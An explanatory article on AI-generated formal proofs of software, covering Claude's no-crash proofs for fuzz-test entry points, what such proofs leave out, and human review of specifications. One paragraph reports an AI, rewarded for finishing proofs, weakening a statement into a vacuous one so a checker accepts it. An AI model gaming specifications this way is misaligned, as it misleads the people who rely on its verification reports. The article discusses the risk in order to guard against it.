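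The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. The researchers turned what each test looked for into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a program for checking proofs, verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library.

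*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes about 180 million lines of proofs. Nobody has to read them, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if the AI writing a proof makes things up. A proof is also a strong defence against steering, because no description or claim of earlier approval can make an invalid proof valid.

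Trying to prove a property can also expose flaws. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. When Claude had to change the code first, the proof applies to the repaired version, so anyone still using the old one doesn't have the guarantee.

### What a proof doesn't cover

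A proof covers only the property it states. A payment program proven never to crash could still send every customer's money to the wrong account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says that such logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A program with a no-crash proof can therefore still contain many of the flaws that a dishonest contributor would want to hide.

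The proofs also assume a simplified computer, with a RISC-V processor running a program that does one thing at a time. OpenNET notes that they don't cover faulty hardware or problems that arise when parts of a program run simultaneously. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last.

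Someone who can't get a false proof past a checker can still try to change the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. In their example, an AI had to translate a false claim into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement never applies and a checker will accept a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but anyone can check the example.

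People therefore still have to review the statement, though this can be far less work than reviewing the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, describes AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust, or 0.4% as many. The system accepts a proof only if it matches an approved specification, so the agents can't quietly substitute an easier one. The proofs cover much more than crashes, including whether past messages stay secret if someone later steals a key.

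A firm that uses proofs should write or approve the specification itself, since a contributor who can edit the specification could remove the requirement that their change breaks. The firm should also run the checker itself, because until someone does, "formally verified" in a description is only another claim of earlier approval.

Proofs can replace less of the judgment in auditing and science. A program can prove that a company's totals follow from its ledger, but not that the goods recorded there reached a customer. It can check a theorem in a paper, but not whether the researchers ran the experiment they describe.
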